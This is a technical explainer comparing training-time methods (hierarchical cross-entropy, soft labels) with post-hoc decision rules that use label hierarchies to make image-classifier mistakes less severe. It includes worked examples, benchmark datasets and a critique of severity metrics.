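# Using label hierarchies to make classifier mistakes less severe: training-time methods and post-hoc decision rules compared

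## Class hierarchies and the two points at which a classifier can use them

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. It is usually graded by counting its wrong answers, all weighted equally. Suppose a camera on the front of a self-driving vehicle photographs a car, and one classifier answers "bus" while another answers "lamppost". Both get the same mark, although the first has at least identified something that may pull out into traffic. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) opens with this example. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) contrasts software that mistakes a lamppost for a tree, which matters little, with software that mistakes a person for a tree and so plans its route as if nobody could step into the road.

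A label hierarchy can be used to measure how severe a mistake is. It is a tree whose leaves are the classes to predict and whose inner nodes are broader groups of those classes. A suitable tree often already exists, such as the biological taxonomy or WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. Engineers can use the tree during training, or they can train the classifier as usual and change only the rule that turns its output into a prediction. Researchers disagree about which approach makes mistakes less severe without making them more frequent.

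### From a picture to an answer

A neural network for K classes ends in K scores, one for each class. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities,

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

which are all positive and add up to 1. They are the network's estimate of the posterior, the probability of each class given the picture.

Training adjusts the network's weights (its internal parameters) to lower a loss, a measure of how far the output is from the right answer. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which for one picture equals −log p(c), where c is the true class. It is zero when the true class has all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks. The loss depends only on the probability given to the true class, not on how the rest is divided among the other classes. If the picture shows a bus and the network gives bus 0.35, the loss is 1.05 whether the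 remaining 0.65 goes to cars or to roses. Although the loss does not require it, a network may still learn to place buses near cars because they look alike.

After training, the network needs a decision rule, and the obvious one is to choose the most probable class. The cross-entropy baseline, which every method for making milder mistakes has to beat, combines this rule with ordinary cross-entropy training and so ignores the hierarchy altogether.

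### Distance in the tree

The severity of a mistake is usually measured by the height of the lowest common ancestor (LCA) of the true and predicted classes, which is the smallest group that contains both. Its height is the number of steps on the longest path from it down to a leaf. A correct answer has a severity of 0. Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010), in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, give an example from WordNet. Calling a sailboat any kind of aircraft has a severity of 6, because the smallest group that contains both, "craft", has a height of 6.

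A much smaller tree, with four classes from an illustration by Karthik and colleagues, is enough to show how the methods work. Rose and sunflower are plants, bus and car are vehicles, and the root joins the two groups. A mistake within a group has severity 1, and a mistake across groups has severity 2. Suppose a trained model, given some picture, outputs the probabilities in the last row.

| Answer | True class: rose | True class: sunflower | True class: bus | True class: car |
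|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| sunflower | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| bus | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| car | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| *Model's probability* | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The most probable class is rose, even though the model assigns a total probability of 0.55 to the two vehicles and only 0.45 to the two plants. The most-probable-class rule gives rose because it compares individual leaf classes without summing the probabilities within each group.

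Deng and colleagues point out that LCA height is in effect a logarithmic scale, since the number of classes under a node tends to multiply with each step up. In a tree where every node has two children, one more unit of height doubles the number of classes that the model could have confused. LCA height also depends on the tree, which may not reflect visual similarity. WordNet puts tuna the food under "food" and tuna the animal under "fish", so the two are far apart however similar their photographs look.

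A few papers measure severity differently. *Leveraging Class Hierarchies with Metric-Guided Prototype Learning* (Sainte Fare Garnot and Landrieu, 2020) uses the length of the path between the two classes in the tree, which is exactly twice the LCA height when all leaves lie at the same depth. Its cross-entropy model for a set of plant and animal species has a 40.9% error rate and an average path length of 1.993 over all pictures. Dividing by the error rate gives 4.87 per mistake, or 2.44 in LCA height, close to the 2.43 that Bertinetto and colleagues measured for their own baseline on the same species. A reader who misses the factor of two will think one group's models are far worse than the other's.

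### Before training ends, or after

Bertinetto and colleagues sort the training-time methods by which part of the training set-up they change. Suppose a training picture shows a bus. Ordinary training compares the output with a target that has 1 for bus and 0 for every other class. Soft labels change the target by moving some of that 1 from bus to the other classes, with more going to car than to rose. Hierarchical cross-entropy keeps the target but changes the loss, so that it penalises missing the group "vehicle" more than missing "bus" within it. A third kind of method changes the network's architecture, so that it first separates vehicles from plants and then buses from cars. They also mention a regulariser, an extra penalty that steers the weights, but they knew of only one example.

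Other methods work on the features, the internal numbers from which the last layer computes its scores. Sainte Fare Garnot and Landrieu give every class a reference point in feature space and penalise mismatches between the distances separating these points and the distances in the tree, so that similar classes such as buses and cars end up close together.

A post-hoc rule changes only the last step, in which a class is chosen from the probabilities. The weights stay as ordinary training left them, and the four probabilities in the table stay 0.40, 0.05, 0.35 and 0.20. Conditional risk minimisation (CRM), the best-known rule of this kind, picks the class with the lowest expected cost, which here is bus. Karthik and colleagues trace the approach to cost-sensitive classification, an older field in which some methods adapt one type of model, some reweight or resample the training examples, and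 some change only the prediction. The last group is the most general, because its methods can treat the classifier as a black box and accept any table of costs. The classifier therefore doesn't need retraining if the tree changes.

The drawback of that convenience is that the rule in the example uses only four numbers, not the picture itself. If a blurred photograph of a bus and a clear photograph of a rose produce the same four numbers, every post-hoc rule that uses only those numbers gives both the same answer. Only a change to the network can distinguish them. Garg, Sani and Anand (2022) argue for training-time methods in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* on the grounds that a rule applied at the end does not affect the model, whose features come from a loss that ignored the structure of the classes.

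But a training-time method also changes the probabilities for pictures that the baseline got right, and moving probability from bus to car to fit the hierarchy can turn a correct answer into a mild mistake. Karthik and colleagues found that the training-time methods they tested gave up some accuracy to make mistakes milder, and produced less trustworthy probabilities. The two approaches can be combined, because a post-hoc rule accepts probabilities from any model. Garg and colleagues ran CRM on top of most of the training-time methods in their comparison, including their own.

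### Hierarchical cost from 2010 to 2020

The post-hoc idea is older than deep learning's success with images. In 2010 Deng and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,184 categories from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose categories come from WordNet. They used 9 million images, half for training and half for testing. Nobody had tried recognition on that scale before, and the best of their four methods reached an accuracy of only 6.4%, so it mattered what kinds of mistakes the classifiers made.

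Two of the methods were support vector machines, so Deng and colleagues fitted a curve to turn their output scores into probabilities. The other two methods found the most similar training images and used the share of these neighbours in each class as that class's probability. Deng and colleagues then chose the class with the lowest expected LCA height. The average cost fell for all four methods, but the reductions were small in absolute terms, which they attributed to the logarithmic scale. In one of their hand-picked examples, a picture of a whipsnake that the ordinary rule had labelled "sundial", at a cost of 16, became "ribbon snake", at a cost of 3. They also found that the classifiers mostly confused categories that lie close together in WordNet, even though its makers built it to study language, not pictures. This finding may have mattered more in the long run, because a tree of word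 meanings would otherwise be of little help with images.

The same people added the measure to the ImageNet challenge, the yearly contest that came to define progress in the field. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010*, the organisers' slides (Berg, Li and Deng, 2010), reports that 11 teams submitted 35 entries for 1,000 categories. The organisers ranked the entries by plain error and by hierarchical cost, and the two rankings were almost the same. They announced both criteria again the next year, this time with LCA height divided by its maximum (ImageNet, 2011). From 2012 they used only top-5 error, the share of pictures whose true class is missing from the five answers an entry may give. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that they chose it because it was the simplest of three measures that had ranked the entries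 identically. The other two were hierarchical error and top-1 error, the share of pictures whose single answer is wrong.

The 2010 figures may explain why the rankings agreed. Averaged over all pictures, hierarchical cost is the error rate multiplied by the average cost of a mistake. With one answer per picture, the best scores in 2010 were an error of 0.47 and a hierarchical cost of 4.6, against 0.91 and 10.3 for the organisers' baseline. If both best scores belong to the same entry, its error rate was nearly half the baseline's, but its average cost per mistake was only about 14% lower, at 9.8 against 11.3. The ranking by hierarchical cost was therefore mostly a ranking by error. That was a fair reason to simplify a contest but a weaker reason to stop looking at severity, because hierarchical cost might well separate methods designed to lower it, even though it could not separate those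 entries.

In practice, the field stopped measuring how severe mistakes were. A deep neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest, its makers reported only top-1 and top-5 error, and later work did the same. In a 2020 conference paper, Bertinetto and colleagues returned to the question by plotting top-1 error beside the LCA heights of the mistakes for well-known ImageNet networks from the preceding years. Top-1 error had dropped sharply, but the heights had hardly changed. Newer networks made fewer mistakes than their predecessors, and the mistakes they still made were about as severe.

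The shape of the WordNet tree alone does not explain why the distribution of heights has persisted. Bertinetto and colleagues drew random pairs of ImageNet pictures, and the heights for those pairs followed a substantially different distribution. They suggested that the distribution persisted because hardly anyone had been training networks to make milder mistakes. This is a guess from a trend, and the comparison between networks has a weakness, since each network's average covers only the pictures that network got wrong. The paper still revived the subject, and it supplied two new training losses and two data sets for others to test against.

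### Three test beds

Most later experiments use the same three image datasets. The error and severity figures below are for Garg and colleagues' cross-entropy baselines. Severity is the average LCA height, computed over mistakes only. The level counts include the root.

| Test bed | Classes | Tree | Images for training / validation / test | Top-1 error | Mistake severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
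| tieredImageNet-H | 608 | WordNet, height 13 | 425,600 / 15,200 / 15,200 | 30.60% | 7.05 |
| iNaturalist-19 | 1,010 | biological taxonomy, 8 levels | 187,385 / 40,121 / 40,737 | 36.44% | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | added by hand, 6 levels | 45,000 / 5,000 / 10,000 | 22.27% | 2.35 |

tieredImageNet-H began as something else. Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification*, put together 608 ImageNet classes in 34 categories to test how well a model learns new classes from a handful of examples, so their training and test classes did not overlap. Bertinetto and colleagues reshuffled the pictures so that every class appears in training, validation and test. They also had to turn WordNet into a proper tree, because some of its nouns have several parents. For each class they kept the longest path to the root, and they removed inner nodes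 with only one child. Three classes, bubble, traffic sign and traffic light, hung from abstract concepts and needed a new place among physical things.

The tieredImageNet-H hierarchy is lopsided. Garg and colleagues found that for most of its 608 classes, the closest ancestor shared with any other class is more than one step up, so even the mildest possible mistake has a severity above 1. This is why severities on this data set are around 7 for every method. Severities are not comparable across data sets, so a 7 here is not three times as bad as a 2.4 on iNaturalist-19.

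iNaturalist-19 descends from the species photographs that Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2017) introduced in *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset*. Volunteers supply the pictures, and the 2019 edition came with the taxonomy attached. Its tree needs no repair, since every species sits at the same depth. Below the root the levels hold 3, 4, 9, 34, 57, 72 and finally 1,010 nodes, so a species has about 14 classes in its lowest group and a near miss is easy to make. The classes are uneven in size, the largest having 31 times as many pictures as the smallest. As the official test labels are secret, Bertinetto and colleagues cut the public pictures into new parts of 70%, 15% and 15%.

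CIFAR-100 is a much older dataset of small images, with the same number of images in each class. Sainte Fare Garnot and Landrieu added a tree with levels of 2, 4, 8, 20 and 100 classes, and Garg and colleagues adopted that tree.

The networks in these experiments are small. On the two larger datasets, the standard choice is ResNet-18, an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. Because tieredImageNet-H is part of ImageNet, this pretraining may make every method's error on it look lower than it would be on new images. The baselines also differ between papers. On iNaturalist-19, the ResNet-18 baseline has a top-1 error of 44.0% in Bertinetto and colleagues, 40.4% in Karthik and colleagues, who stopped shrinking the images beforehand, and 36.4% in Garg and colleagues, who switched to another training algorithm and added a layer. The baseline error therefore fell by more than seven points without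 any use of the hierarchy. That drop is larger than many of the differences between the methods, so a method's result is meaningful mainly in comparison with the baseline from the same paper.

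## How the severity of mistakes is measured at equal accuracy

Suppose a classifier gets M of N test pictures wrong. Every mistake has an LCA height, and adding these heights up gives the total LCA height, T. The common measures all come from these three numbers:

- top-1 error = M / N
- mistake severity = T / M, the average height over the mistakes only
- hierarchical distance@1 = T / N, the average height over all pictures, where a correct answer counts as zero

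Multiplying the first two cancels M, so

distance@1 = top-1 error × mistake severity.

The cross-entropy baseline that Garg and colleagues trained on iNaturalist-19 made 14,846 mistakes on 40,737 test pictures (averaged over three training runs), with a total LCA height of 35,458. Its top-1 error is therefore 36.44%, and its mistake severity, the average height per mistake, is 2.39. Multiplying the two gives the distance@1 they report, 0.87, which is the average height over all test pictures. Distance@1 is the older measure, used in the 2010 ImageNet contest as the hierarchical cost. Bertinetto and colleagues added mistake severity when they revived the subject, and researchers soon disagreed over which measure to trust.

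### How extra mistakes can improve the score

If a model misclassifies 30 of 100 pictures and each mistake has height 7, its mistake severity is 7.0 and its distance@1 is 2.10. A second model makes the same 30 mistakes plus 10 more of height 3, on pictures that the first model got right. The total height rises from 210 to 240, but it is now divided by 40 mistakes, so mistake severity falls to 6.0. Distance@1 rises to 2.40. The second model has the better mistake severity even though it does worse on ten pictures and better on none. Mistake severity improves in this way whenever the additional mistakes are milder, on average, than the existing ones.

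Karthik and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They counted the mistakes at each height for hierarchical cross-entropy (HXE) and soft-label models whose mistake severity looked much better than that of the plain cross-entropy baseline. These models made about as many severe mistakes as the baseline but many more mild ones, and the number of mild mistakes grew as the training put more emphasis on the hierarchy.

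A year later, Garg and colleagues published figures from their own training runs that can be used to check this. For each level of the iNaturalist-19 tree, they report how often a model's answer falls in the right group. Since all species sit at the same depth, subtracting the figures for neighbouring levels gives the share of pictures with a mistake of each height. The table compares their baseline with a soft-label model at a strong setting, which moves a lot of the target probability away from the true class.

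| Share of all test pictures | Cross-entropy baseline | Soft labels, strong setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes of height 1 | 21.6% | 55.6% |
| Mistakes of height 2 to 4 | 10.0% | 14.3% |
| Mistakes of height 5 to 7 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| All mistakes (top-1 error) | 36.4% | 74.7% |
| *Mistake severity* | 2.39 | 1.82 |
| *Distance@1* | 0.87 | 1.36 |

The soft-label model has the lowest mistake severity of any model in that comparison, but it makes as many bad mistakes as the baseline. This is an extreme case, since nobody would deploy a classifier with an error of 75%, but milder versions appear in ordinary results. In Bertinetto and colleagues' table for tieredImageNet-H, one HXE model lowers mistake severity from 6.97 to 6.58 but raises distance@1 from 2.20 to 2.45.

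### The trouble with distance@1, and what equal accuracy fixes

Karthik and colleagues recommended distance@1 instead, because extra mistakes can only raise it. Garg and colleagues objected that a model can lower its distance@1 just by being right more often, since each correct answer adds a zero to the average. A model that makes 25 mistakes of height 8 in 100 pictures scores 2.00, which is better than the 2.10 of the first model above, even though all its mistakes are worse.

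Distance@1 closely tracks top-1 error. When Bertinetto and colleagues plotted one against the other, the methods they tested fell almost on a straight line. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) tested ten pretrained ImageNet classifiers on 50,000 images, and ranking them by distance@1 gave the same order as ranking them by top-1 error. Top-1 error ranged from 17.9% to 32.3%, so the worst model made 80% more mistakes than the best. Mistake severity, which is distance@1 divided by top-1 error, ranged only from about 7.5 to 8.2, so the number of mistakes determined the order. However, none of the ten models was trained to use a hierarchy, and the agreement might be weaker among models built to make milder mistakes.

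Both criticisms are right, because the two measures are useful for different purposes. If LCA height correctly measures how bad a mistake is, distance@1 is the average harm per picture, and someone choosing a model to use should want it low. A researcher who wants to know whether a hierarchy made the mistakes milder needs to separate that effect from a change in the number of mistakes. Distance@1 can't separate them, and mistake severity can't either when the models make different numbers of mistakes, because each model's average then covers a different set of pictures. If a model corrects some of its near misses and changes nothing else, its mistake severity gets worse even though it makes fewer mistakes.

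Comparing models with the same top-1 error avoids this problem. The number of mistakes, M, is then the same for both, so mistake severity, distance@1 and total LCA height all rank them alike. Garg and colleagues' test is that the total height should fall while the number of mistakes stays the same or falls too. Their method, HAF, gives an unusually clear example on CIFAR-100. It made 2,227 mistakes in 10,000 pictures, exactly as many as the baseline, but its total LCA height was about 5% lower, at 4,993 against 5,243.

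Two methods rarely have exactly the same error. HXE and soft labels both have a setting that controls how strongly the hierarchy affects training, so a researcher can adjust it until the error is close to the baseline's, or train at several settings and compare curves of error against severity. How close the errors need to be depends on how much results vary between training runs. For the main methods on iNaturalist-19, mistake severity varied by roughly 0.01 between Garg and colleagues' runs, so a difference of 0.1 between methods is well beyond that variation, but 0.01 is not.

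If the number of mistakes can't be matched, a comparison should report both that number and the total height. A model that is lower on both is better. A model that makes more mistakes but has a smaller total height is better only if the heights are a believable measure of how bad each mistake is, because the claim then depends on several mild mistakes being preferable to one severe one.

### Distance@k measures the runners-up

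The classes a classifier ranks below its top choice can matter too, such as when a search engine shows several results or a person checking an uncertain identification looks through a shortlist. Hierarchical distance@k includes these classes by averaging the LCA heights between the true class and the k highest-ranked classes for each picture, then averaging over all pictures.

Karthik and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that sees a pole. The shortlist "pole, lamppost, tree" is better than "pole, person, building", because its wrong entries are more like a pole. But both lists start with "pole", so a car that acts only on the first entry behaves the same in both cases, even though distance@3 is lower for the first list.

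For larger k, most of the average comes from classes ranked below the model's top answer. At least 19 of the 20 classes in distance@20 are wrong for every picture, so a method can improve the score a great deal by reordering the runners-up. When Garg and colleagues applied conditional risk minimisation to their iNaturalist-19 baseline, distance@20 fell from 3.25 to 1.86, while top-1 error stayed within a tenth of a point and mistake severity fell only from 2.39 to 2.33. A system that shows a shortlist would therefore benefit much more than one that gives a single answer.

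Distance@k is a crude measure even of ranking, because an average ignores order. Sani and Anand (2025), in *Hier-COS*, took the best possible top 20 for every CIFAR-100 test picture, with the true class first and the others in order of distance, and then reversed each list. Top-1 accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, but distance@20 stayed at 2.06. When they compared trained models, one had a correctly ordered top 20 for about 74% of pictures and another for about 64%, but the first model's distance@20 was only 0.01 lower. They propose replacing distance@k with the Hierarchically Ordered Preference Score, which compares the order of the predictions with the order implied by the tree and also considers whether the top answer is right.

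Distance@k can also depend on classes to which the model gives almost no probability. Among the ten classifiers that Hilfiker and colleagues tested, distance@5 was almost uncorrelated with top-1 error (rank correlation −0.07). ResNet-50 had the third-lowest error but the worst distance@5. They attribute this to networks of this type putting too much probability on their first choice and spreading the rest thinly over the tree, so the classes ranked second to fifth get very little.

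### Scoring the probabilities themselves

Distance@1 and distance@k use a model's probabilities only to rank the classes. Hilfiker and colleagues object that this makes both measures improper in the sense used in forecasting. A score is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can't expect to do better by stating different ones. It is strictly proper if stating any other probabilities does worse on average.

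The rose-and-bus example from the previous section shows that a model can get a better distance@1 by outputting wrong probabilities. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.40 for rose, 0.05 for sunflower, 0.35 for bus and 0.20 for car. A model that outputs these probabilities ranks rose first, and its expected LCA height is 1.15. A model that incorrectly ranks bus first has an expected height of 1.10.

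As an alternative, they propose the Resistance score. For a stated distribution p and a true class i, it is

S(p, i) = Σ_j p_j d(i, j) − ½ Σ_j Σ_k p_j p_k d(j, k),

where d is the number of steps along the tree from one class to another. The first term is the average distance from the true class. The second subtracts a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread over the tree, and without it an overconfident model would come out ahead. A lower score is better. If the picture shows a bus, the probabilities above give 2.20 − 1.17 = 1.03. Now swap the figures for rose and car, so that rose has 0.20 and car has 0.40. Cross-entropy stays at 1.05, because the probability of bus hasn't changed. The Resistance score drops to 0.75, because more of the probability is on vehicles.

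A proper score is clearly better for judging a model's probabilities, but the case for it is weaker when a system has to give one answer. If LCA height really measures how severe a mistake is, "bus" is the better answer in the example, and distance@1 correctly gives it the better score. Models still need to be compared at equal accuracy under a proper score. The Resistance score ranked the ten classifiers almost exactly as top-1 error did, with a correlation of 0.99. It was more informative for models that were already close in accuracy. EfficientNet-B2 and ViT-S/16 had errors of 20.7% and 21.2%, but ViT-S/16 had the better Resistance score (1.10 against 1.18), even though its single answers were slightly worse by distance@1.

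### Why tieredImageNet-H scores hardly move

LCA height also depends on the shape of the tree, and the lopsided tree of tieredImageNet-H makes differences hard to see. A group's height is the distance to its furthest leaf. If a class is attached directly to a group that also contains a branch seven steps long, confusing that class with any other member of the group gives a height of at least 7, however alike the two look. Such cases keep the minimum height of a mistake above 1 for most classes.

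A method can reduce only the part of the average severity above the minimum. If the lowest achievable severity were 5, a fall from 7.05 to 6.98 would be 1% of the reported figure but more than 3% of what any method could remove. In practice the differences are often too small to interpret. Four of Garg and colleagues' models had top-1 errors between 30.5% and 30.7% on tieredImageNet-H, and mistake severities between 7.00 and 7.05. Repeated runs of a single method varied by up to 0.02. A method that has no visible effect on tieredImageNet-H may still work on iNaturalist-19, where most species have close relatives.

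One remedy is to replace step counts with a similarity based on information content, one of the measures listed in *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2025). It depends on how specific the shared group is, not on how many levels the hierarchy has above or below it. Bertinetto and colleagues had already tried a distance of this kind, the Jiang-Conrath distance, and saw no meaningful difference from LCA height. Step-counting may therefore distort comparisons between methods less than the odd-looking averages suggest.

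### Is distance in the tree a measure of harm?

All of these measures assume that a mistake across a larger distance is worse. Bertinetto and colleagues' motivating example casts doubt on this. In their example, mistaking a person for a tree is far worse than mistaking a lamppost for a tree. But in WordNet, a person and a tree are both organisms, while a lamppost is an artefact and shares only a broader group with a tree, so the worse mistake has the lower LCA height.

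The severity of a mistake also depends on the application. In *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation*, Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025) point out that calling a house cat a jaguar is probably a smaller mistake than calling it a dog in DNA work, but probably a larger one on a trail camera that watches for dangerous wildlife. Their method lets the tester assign a weight to every edge of the tree, with the weights on each path from the root to a leaf adding up to 1. When the true and predicted classes are both leaves, the prediction's score is the total weight of the edges shared by the paths to them, and the penalty is 1 minus that score. With heavy weights on the edges near the root, confusing two broad groups gets a large penalty and confusing classes within a group gets a small one.

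The choice of weights can decide which model scores higher. Lanus and colleagues compared invented models, including a cautious one that answered with broad groups and another that gave specific answers that were often slightly wrong. On one of their scores, the cautious model won by 0.89 to 0.74 when most of the weight was near the leaves, but the other model won by 0.98 to 0.96 when most of it was near the root. On a related score, the leaf-heavy weights even ranked a model that always chose the furthest class above the cautious one, 0.77 to 0.62. They haven't yet tried the scheme on real classifiers, and they leave open how a tester should choose the weights.

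That freedom is a reason to avoid weights altogether. *InformedXRD* (2026), a benchmark for identifying a crystal's symmetry from X-ray measurements of a powder, counts the steps between symmetry groups because the result is a whole number that others can check, "free of subjective severity weights". The argument works well there because the steps directly measure how far the predicted symmetry is from the true one, which is the quantity of interest.

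Tree distance works less well as a measure of severity in medicine. *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation* (2026) defines the severity of a mismatch between two drugs as 1 − d/D, where d is the depth of their lowest common ancestor in the standard drug classification and D is the depth of the tree. In support, it cites earlier work that used distance in this classification to measure how similar drugs' therapeutic uses are. Tree distance is therefore a reasonable guide to whether one drug could replace another. It is a much poorer guide to harm, because a patient who is allergic to one drug may also be in danger from the drug closest to it in the tree.

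Hilfiker and colleagues say their Resistance score requires a tree that reflects real similarity and pictures that each have one clear label. As an example that fails the second condition, they show an ImageNet photograph of a dog and a moped, about equally prominent, labelled only with the dog's breed. One of the ten classifiers gave the correct breed a probability of 0.49 and "moped" 0.14, which describes the picture well. Its distance@1 is zero because the top answer is right, but the probability it gave "moped" worsens its Resistance score, because "moped" is far from any dog in the tree.

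Even with weighted edges, any score based on the lowest common ancestor of two leaf classes is the same in both directions. Mistaking a person for a tree therefore gets the same penalty as mistaking a tree for a person, even though the second mistake only makes a car brake unnecessarily. Penalizing the first mistake more heavily requires a full table of penalties, with a separate entry for each combination of true and predicted class.

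## Changing the loss: hierarchical cross-entropy and soft labels

Bertinetto and colleagues proposed two ways to make cross-entropy take the tree into account. Hierarchical cross-entropy (HXE) changes the loss, and soft labels change the target. Neither needs a different network, and each has one setting that controls how much the hierarchy matters, with ordinary cross-entropy at one end of the range. With unlimited data and a network that can fit anything, HXE leads to the same answers as ordinary cross-entropy, while soft labels can lead to different ones. Researchers still usually test the two side by side as variants of one idea.

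### Hierarchical cross-entropy

A picture shows a bus if it shows a vehicle and that vehicle is a bus, so

p(bus) = p(vehicle) × p(bus | vehicle).

In the running example, the two vehicles have a total probability of 0.55. The conditional probability of a bus given a vehicle is 0.35 / 0.55 = 0.64, and multiplying this by 0.55 gives back 0.35. In a deeper tree, the product has one factor for each step from the root to the class.

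Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Ordinary cross-entropy gives every term in the sum the same weight. HXE multiplies each term by exp(−α × depth), where depth is the number of steps from the root and α is a setting of zero or more:

HXE = −Σ_v exp(−α · depth(v)) · log p(v | parent of v).

The sum runs over the nodes v on the path to the true class, leaving out the root. If the picture shows a bus and α is 0.5, the loss is 0.53:

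| Step | Depth | Weight | −log probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| root to vehicle | 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| vehicle to bus | 2 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

With α = 0, both weights are 1 and the loss equals ordinary cross-entropy, 1.05. If rose and car swap probabilities, as in the Resistance score example, cross-entropy doesn't change, but HXE falls from 0.53 to 0.45 because "vehicle" becomes more probable.

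Each step down the tree counts e^(−α) times as much as the step above it, so the same α has a stronger effect in a deeper tree. In the iNaturalist-19 taxonomy, where every species is seven steps from the root, α = 0.1 gives the first step 1.8 times the weight of the last, and α = 0.5 gives it 20 times. The longest path in tieredImageNet-H has 13 steps, and α = 0.5 gives the first about 400 times the weight of the last. The distinction between two similar classes at the bottom of such a path contributes almost nothing to the loss.

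For a picture of a bus, ordinary cross-entropy pushes down each wrong class's pre-softmax score in proportion to that class's probability, so in the example it pushes rose down twice as hard as car. HXE with α = 0.5 pushes rose down seven times as hard as car, because lowering car's score would also make "vehicle" less probable. At α = 0.9, the highest value Bertinetto and colleagues tried, HXE even pushes car's score up slightly.

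Garg and colleagues regroup the terms to show that HXE is a weighted sum of ordinary cross-entropies, one for each level of the tree. In the example, 0.37 times the cross-entropy for "bus" plus 0.24 times the cross-entropy for "vehicle" again gives 0.53.

A network can supply the conditional probabilities in two ways. It can have a separate softmax for each group of siblings, as the object detector YOLO-v2 does, or one softmax over all the leaves, from which the loss computes the group probabilities by addition. Bertinetto and colleagues tried both and got better results on every measure with the single softmax. With the single softmax, the network also doesn't need the tree once it is trained.

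### Why the ideal HXE network still answers "rose"

Suppose that a large number of pictures look the same to the network, and that 40% of them show roses, 5% sunflowers, 35% buses and 20% cars. These shares are the true posterior, q. The average HXE over the pictures splits into one part for each inner node u of the tree:

average HXE = Σ_u q(u) × [ −Σ_v w(v) · q(v | u) · log p(v | u) ],

where v runs over the children of u and w(v) is the weight exp(−α × depth). Siblings have the same depth and so the same weight, which can be moved outside the inner sum. What remains is an ordinary cross-entropy between the true shares of the children and the shares that the network gives them, and it is smallest when the two agree. A sufficiently flexible network can choose the shares at each node independently, so it can minimise all the parts at once by making p equal to q. Changing α changes how much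 each part counts, but the minimum stays where it was.

The ideal network therefore gives rose 0.40 and bus 0.35 whatever α is, and its most probable class is still rose. Bertinetto and colleagues did not include this result when they introduced HXE. Urbani, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) proved in *Harnessing Superclasses for Learning from Hierarchical Databases* that HXE is a proper scoring rule. Hilfiker and colleagues proved that it is strictly proper for every α ≥ 0, and add that researchers could have used it to evaluate models as well as to train them.

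The proof requires siblings to have equal weights. Engineers often weight whole examples instead, for instance to make rare classes count more, which changes the ideal output. *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026) gives the formula for weighted cross-entropy. If the weight depends only on the true class, the ideal probability of each class is its true probability times its weight, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Giving buses twice the weight of the other classes would change the ideal output in the example to 0.52 for bus and 0.30 for rose.

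A loss can also lose this property by accident. Urbani and colleagues consider the simplest hierarchical loss, which adds up −log p for the true class and for every group that contains it. This loss has the property only if all classes have the same number of groups above them. Suppose a root has two equally likely branches, a single class and a group of two classes. The loss counts the group twice, once for itself and once through its members, so a network that minimizes the loss would give the group a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/2. HXE avoids this problem because its weights, after the regrouping by level, add up to e^(−α) on the path to every class, however long the path is.

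So if HXE changes an answer, it does so because real networks don't learn the ideal probabilities. A network may lack the capacity to get every probability right, it may have seen too few pictures, or its training may stop before the loss reaches its minimum. Some probabilities will then be wrong, and HXE penalizes errors between broad groups more than errors within them.

Urbani and colleagues tested the effect of training set size by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 and a much smaller network on three datasets, including iNaturalist-19, using from a small fraction of the training data to the full set. They repeated each experiment three times on different subsets. When training images were scarce, HXE and their own loss, which spreads the weight over the levels differently, had a consistently lower distance@1 than cross-entropy at about the same accuracy, so their mistakes were milder. With large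 training sets there was little difference. Their explanation is that a network with enough images can learn the regularities of the hierarchy from the data.

The theory doesn't guarantee that HXE preserves accuracy in practice. In the same experiments, α = 0.5 was usually less accurate than α = 0.1 and sometimes did worse than plain cross-entropy. A large α gives fine distinctions so little weight that a real network may never learn them properly.

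### Soft labels

When the true class is C, the soft-label target for class A is

y(A | C) = exp(−β · d(A, C)) / Z(C),

where d is the LCA height of the two classes divided by the height of the whole tree, and Z(C) is the number that makes the targets add up to 1. In the running example d is 0 for the right class, 0.5 for its sibling and 1 for the two classes in the other group. A very large β puts nearly the whole target on the true class, which is ordinary training. As β approaches 0, every class gets the same share.

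Bertinetto and colleagues suggest that soft labels can represent the doubt of a human labeller who might confuse similar classes, or can serve as a way to make the network respond similarly to similar classes. The method resembles label smoothing, a common technique that moves a little of the target probability to all the other classes equally.

The ideal output follows from averaging the targets. If the true posterior is q, the average loss is −Σ_A r(A) log p(A), with

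r(A) = Σ_C q(C) · y(A | C).

This is again a cross-entropy, now between r and the network's output, so its minimum is at p = r. The ideal network outputs r, a version of the posterior in which each class has passed some of its probability to its relatives. For the running example, this gives:

| | rose | sunflower | bus | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True posterior | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.350 | 0.200 |
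| Target for a picture of a bus, β = 2 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.610 | 0.225 |
| *Ideal output, β = 2* | 0.301 | 0.166 | 0.296 | 0.238 |
| Target for a picture of a bus, β = 1 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.427 | 0.259 |
| *Ideal output, β = 1* | 0.270 | 0.211 | 0.272 | 0.247 |

Rose is still the most probable class at β = 2, but bus is the most probable at β = 1. The change happens at β = 2 ln 2, about 1.39. Bus overtakes rose because it receives more probability from car than rose can receive from sunflower.

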